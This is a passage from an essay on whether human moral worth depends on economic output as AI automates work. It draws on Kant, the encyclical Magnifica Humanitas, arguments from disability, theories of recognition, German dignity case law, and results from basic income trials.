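Neth calls the other remedy "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can think of, pursue it for a while, and if things get worse, stop and look for a better one. This doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since things might get worse right away. But it requires much less knowledge, because people need to know only whether life is getting better or worse overall, and they don't have to agree on a formula.

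Even that can be hard to know in time. In Neth's example with output and the goods it omits, true utility rose for one step and then fell for three. If each step took a year and the figures arrived two years late, the society would learn of the first fall only when utility had reached its lowest point. This delay is realistic. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reports average delays of two to four years for several of its indicators, while governments publish GDP every quarter.

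People also need to know *why* things are getting worse. A war or a natural disaster could reduce well-being even while the policy was helping, which might lead a government to abandon a good measure. Good luck could also hide the damage done by a bad measure.

Finally, somebody has to be able to stop a failing policy. Neth notes that a policy may continue for legal or institutional reasons after people know it is failing. A firm that stopped automating might lose its customers to a competitor that continued. People who have lost work or care are likely to notice the harm first, so this remedy would work best while they still have enough influence to make others stop.

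## Can human worth be separated from output?

A better measure of human worth would still grade people, and anyone could lose the grade they had. Many philosophers and religious thinkers hold instead that moral worth is not a quantity, that nobody earns it, and that nobody can have more of it than anyone else.

### Price and dignity

The best-known version of this view comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant wrote that a thing has a price if something equivalent can take its place, and a dignity if nothing can. He held that "skill and industry in labor" have a market price, while keeping promises and helping others on principle have dignity, even when the help fails.

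On Kant's account, a thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, but nothing can replace a person. If a machine can produce the same pages as a translator, the pages have a price in this sense. The translator's market value falls, but the machine has not replaced the translator as a person.

Kant based dignity on autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by moral laws that one could will for everybody. He therefore held that people must treat humanity "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" leaves room for ordinary employment. An agency may hire a translator to produce pages, or buy a machine to produce them instead, but it may not act as though the translator mattered only for the pages. Kant did not think that dignity excuses idleness, and he argued that a rational person could not want everyone to neglect their talents.

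The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* warns against crediting Kant alone with the modern idea of dignity. Until about 1830 to 1850, "dignity" usually meant high rank, as it did for Hobbes, and seldom meant the unearned worth of every person. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks the modern idea arose when societies extended to everyone a rank once reserved for nobles. If so, people established equal dignity over time and could also let it weaken.

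### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV reaches a similar conclusion from religious premises. It is an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, about protecting people in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026), 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that founded the Church's modern teaching on work.

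Leo XIV distinguishes four senses of dignity.

| Sense | What it refers to | Can it fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | How well a person chooses and acts | Yes |
| Social | A person's living conditions and the respect others actually give | Yes |
| Existential | How a person sees their own worth | Yes |
| Ontological | The worth every human being has simply by existing | No |

Ontological dignity corresponds to moral worth, and social dignity includes social standing. With these distinctions, Leo XIV can call unemployment a grave evil without implying that unemployed people are worth less. A worker who loses a job may lose the respect of others and come to feel worthless, but keeps full ontological dignity.

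He calls it "particularly insidious" to think that people must earn or justify their worth, and that efficient people have more of it. He writes that a person's value "does not depend on what they achieve or produce", because God created every human being and loves each of them unconditionally. Readers who don't believe this need a different reason to accept his conclusion.

### The argument from disability

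Some people with severe disabilities will never produce anything that anyone would pay for. Almost everyone thinks it would still be terribly wrong to hurt or neglect them. If that is right, a person's moral worth can't come from their output.

Research ethics already reflects the conviction that human worth does not depend on output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, researchers may enrol cognitively disabled people in a potentially harmful study only if the participants are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and their legal representatives consent. None of these conditions concerns what the participants could earn.

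The same cases are a problem for Kant. He bases dignity on autonomy, so someone who could never reason about how to act might not have dignity. The philosophers Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, who think moral status depends on mental capacities, question whether people with the most severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as other people. Eva Kittay rejects their view. She doubts that anyone has good grounds to say a particular human being lacks the relevant capacities, and she thinks people's relationships also matter to moral status.

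Philosophers have offered several secular arguments for including everybody. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* argues that most people with profound disabilities are persons in the morally important sense, and that any who are not deserve equal consideration because of their special relation to persons. Other philosophers appeal to membership of the human species. None of these arguments is likely to convince every opponent. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* concludes that Kittay and McMahan both rely in the end on deeply held convictions about whom to include.

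But this dispute doesn't support judging people by output. The two sides disagree about whether mental capacities or relationships confer moral status, and neither thinks that earnings do. On either view, a translator who loses work to a machine keeps the same moral status, because the translator's mind and family are the same as before.

Philosophers who base moral status on a capacity also usually treat that capacity as a threshold. John Rawls compared meeting it to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge. A brilliant reasoner is no more a person than an adequate one. Nobody above the threshold can gain moral worth by scoring higher, so there is nothing to maximise, though people with power can still argue about where to set the threshold.

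Dignity does not have to be unique to human beings. The philosopher Remy Debes points out that if rationality turned out to be the best basis for dignity, humans would have no reason to give up theirs if they discovered that whales or Martians were rational too. The same would be true of a rational machine. A claim to respect that doesn't depend on being unique or the best therefore holds no matter what machines learn to do.

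Ruan (2026) applies this reasoning to automation in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. Machines may lower the market value of people's work without lowering people's own worth, so treating lost wages as evidence of lost worth "commits a category error". A category error applies an idea to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks how much a symphony weighs.

Ruan is right if worth and price are different kinds of thing. But Hobbes thought they were the same, and calling his view a category error does not refute it. The argument from disability is a stronger objection to Hobbes. If worth is price, a person whose work nobody will ever buy has no worth, and few people would accept that.

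### Why contribution still matters

Even if moral worth doesn't depend on output, people may still need to contribute something. Most debates about fairness concern how a society distributes income. In *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), the political philosopher Michael Sandel argues for *contributive justice* as well, meaning a fair chance to do work that others need and to win esteem for it. If a government responds to factory closures with benefits and cheap imports, former workers may be able to buy as much as before, but these measures don't restore the useful work and esteem they lost.

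Sandel distinguishes the value of a contribution from its market price. His example is a television drama about a chemistry teacher who earns far more by making illegal drugs than he did by teaching, although he contributed more as a teacher. Sandel therefore wants citizens to debate which contributions deserve esteem instead of leaving the answer to the market.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth describes three kinds of recognition that people need. Love gives them self-confidence, equal legal rights give them self-respect, and esteem for what they contribute gives them a sense of their own value. In modern societies, people have won this esteem largely through work. Honneth adds that the prevailing idea of what counts as a contribution has often been biased. Societies long treated housework as something women did by nature, and gave them little credit for it.

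Leo XIV also defends work. He writes that it "expresses and enhances the dignity of our lives", and that financial assistance may be necessary in emergencies but can't be the only response to poverty. He thinks a technically advanced society that employed only a small fraction of its people would condemn many of the rest to forced inactivity. He wants protecting jobs to be the general rule, and governments to make access to work for all a high priority.

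That goal would be hard to reach if machines could do most work for less than a living wage. Governments could pay employers to keep people on, but those workers might notice that nobody needed their work. Leo XIV partly anticipates this problem. He wants societies where work is shrinking to rethink the connection between work and citizenship, so that people without jobs can still take part in social life. He also calls for progressive redistribution and new rights of access to essential goods.

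Sandel and Honneth face a similar difficulty, because a contribution can be esteemed only if somebody values it. Their arguments are strongest for work such as care and volunteering, which people may still want from each other even if machines can do it.

### Equal worth and unequal esteem

One can consistently believe that everyone has equal moral worth and that contributions deserve esteem. Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect explains how. A hospital can treat a celebrated surgeon and an unemployed labourer strictly in order of medical need, even if the town names a street after the surgeon. The hospital gives both patients the respect due to every person, while the street name recognises the surgeon's achievements. Honneth similarly treats legal rights as equal and esteem as unequal.

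Human worth and output are hard to keep apart in practice. Voters who admire only workers may elect a government that makes health care depend on working, as the new Medicaid rule does for some adults. The legal scholar Oscar Schachter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raised a related problem. Many political theories hold that large gaps in wealth and power let some people dominate others, which is incompatible with equal dignity, but removing those gaps may require coercion that also conflicts with dignity.

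A society can limit the problem by guaranteeing people certain things whatever others think of them, such as a vote, a fair trial, medical care and enough to live on. This doesn't require making everyone equally rich or admired, but the guarantee has to hold even when the people paying for it want to stop.

### Does declaring dignity change anything?

If a finance ministry funded schools only because it needed skilled taxpayers, it would lose that reason once machines did the work, and a declaration of human dignity would not restore it.

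Leo XIV warns that governments may declare rights in a "purely formal sense" while violations continue openly or in secret. He traces this to people no longer agreeing on why rights are universal. Those in power might therefore one day deny rights that now seem untouchable. Likewise, he says it is not enough to state that women have equal dignity, because laws and access to jobs and education have to reflect it.

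Two historical examples support the warning. The American Declaration of Independence proclaimed equality and inalienable rights in 1776, when slavery was legal in all thirteen colonies. In 1848 a French decree called slavery an assault on human dignity, but it mattered because it also abolished slavery, which took a legal power away from slave owners.

Waldron sees no contradiction in saying that dignity is inherent and also that people must work to establish it. An enslaved person can be free by right while in chains, and the right is a reason to remove the chains. The philosopher Laura Valentini thinks that debates about inherent dignity distract from the main political purpose of human rights, which is to limit what powerful actors can do. To judge a declaration by that purpose, one would ask who can go to court, whom they can sue and whether the loser has to obey.

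Social contract theories of justice often describe society as a bargain that benefits everyone who joins it. Silvers and Stein explain the difficulty this creates for disabled people, since productive people seem to have no reason to include anyone who contributes nothing. If machines made most people's work worthless, most people would face the same difficulty.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Beyond the Social Contract*, rejects the idea that people join a society only for advantage. In her account, a person leaves the state of nature because she can't imagine "being whole in an existence without shared ends". The Rumpus' *A Theory of Social Justice* (2009) quotes an interview in which Nussbaum adds that people also cooperate out of love, compassion and respect for human dignity. If she is right, a declaration can affect behaviour directly, because some of the officials and voters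 who hear it will act on it. The law still needs some way to compel those who won't.

Germany's constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable, and the courts have enforced this. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this clause, together with the constitution's commitment to a welfare state, gives everyone a right to the minimum needed for a decent life. In 2019 the court considered a law that let job centres cut benefits by 30%, 60% or 100% if people repeatedly refused work or training. It ruled out the two larger cuts as the law then stood, and said that people do not lose their dignity by behaving in ways that others consider unworthy.

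The court limited this protection by allowing the state to withhold support from people who turn down a suitable job that would let them support themselves. In 2024 parliament relied on that exception to let job centres stop the standard benefit for up to two months. Still, a declaration about dignity changed what a government paid to people who were not working, because they could sue and the government obeyed the judges.

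A payment can be cut when people have no enforceable right to it, as happened in Alaska. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year because the legislature and governor must approve the money for the dividend each year.

Leo XIV suggests a further basis for such a right in the Catholic teaching that the earth's goods are meant for everyone and that private property is subordinate to this purpose. He extends the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data. People would then have a claim on some of what machines produce without working for it. Ruan also wants people to have claims on output that don't depend entirely on a job. Either proposal would need laws that create taxes, shares or rights of access, and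 voters would have to win those laws while they still had bargaining power.

### What happens when income does not depend on work

Several trials have paid people an income whether or not they worked. The table describes three of them.

| | Finland | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2017–2018 | 2020–2023 | 2021–2024 |
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone |
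| Monthly payment | €560 | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| Comparison group | About 173,000 people on similar benefits | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | 1,580 people |
| Work | About 6 more days a year | About 1.3 fewer hours a week | No clear change |
| Well-being | Higher life satisfaction | Less stress at first, but no lasting gain | Higher life satisfaction |

In Finland's basic income trial, the payment was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced. The main differences were that recipients did not have to look for work and kept the payment if they found a job. The trial therefore tested the removal of conditions more than extra income. Between November 2017 and October 2018, recipients worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the comparison group. The government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits during that period, so researchers can't attribute the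 whole difference to the basic income.

Finnish basic income recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. They also reported less mental strain and more trust in other people and in public institutions. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the telephone survey, so these results may be misleading if contented people were more willing to take part.

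The American study, by the non-profit organisation OpenResearch, gave people a real increase in income of $12,000 a year. In results published in 2024, recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group. Not counting the payments, they also earned about $1,500 a year less, equal to about an eighth of what they received. They spent much of the time they gained on leisure. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

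In the German results, published in 2025, recipients and the comparison group both worked about 40 hours a week on average. Recipients were more satisfied with their lives, had better mental health and spent more time with friends. But with only 122 recipients, the researchers could easily have missed a small change in working hours.

These results count against the fear that most people would stop working once they had an unconditional income. They are much weaker evidence about recipients' social standing. The Finnish questions about trust come closest, but they measured what recipients thought of others, and none of the main results show whether others thought differently of recipients. The Austrian job guarantee did raise participants' sense of social recognition, which suggests that a job may provide something these payments don't.

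People also knew that the payments would end. A German recipient who gave up a career at 30 would have had to find another job at 33, so it made sense to keep working. If the payments had been permanent, more people might have quit.

The few recipients also couldn't change the society around them. Their friends and neighbours still had jobs and expected others to work. The payments were too small in total to affect wages, rents or taxes the way a national scheme would.

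Larger programmes deal with some of these problems. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for 12 years. After two years, researchers found no overall fall in work, though many people had moved from wage labour into their own businesses. Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to almost everyone, and the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had not reduced total employment. But both payments are too small to replace a local wage.

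In all of these places, employers and customers still needed people's work. Recipients could take a job, and taxpayers or donors had already decided to fund the payments. The trials therefore could not test whether a society would keep supporting people, or think well of them, once it no longer needed their work. Even in Finland, where the state still needed its workers, the government decided in 2018 not to extend the trial, before researchers had published any results.
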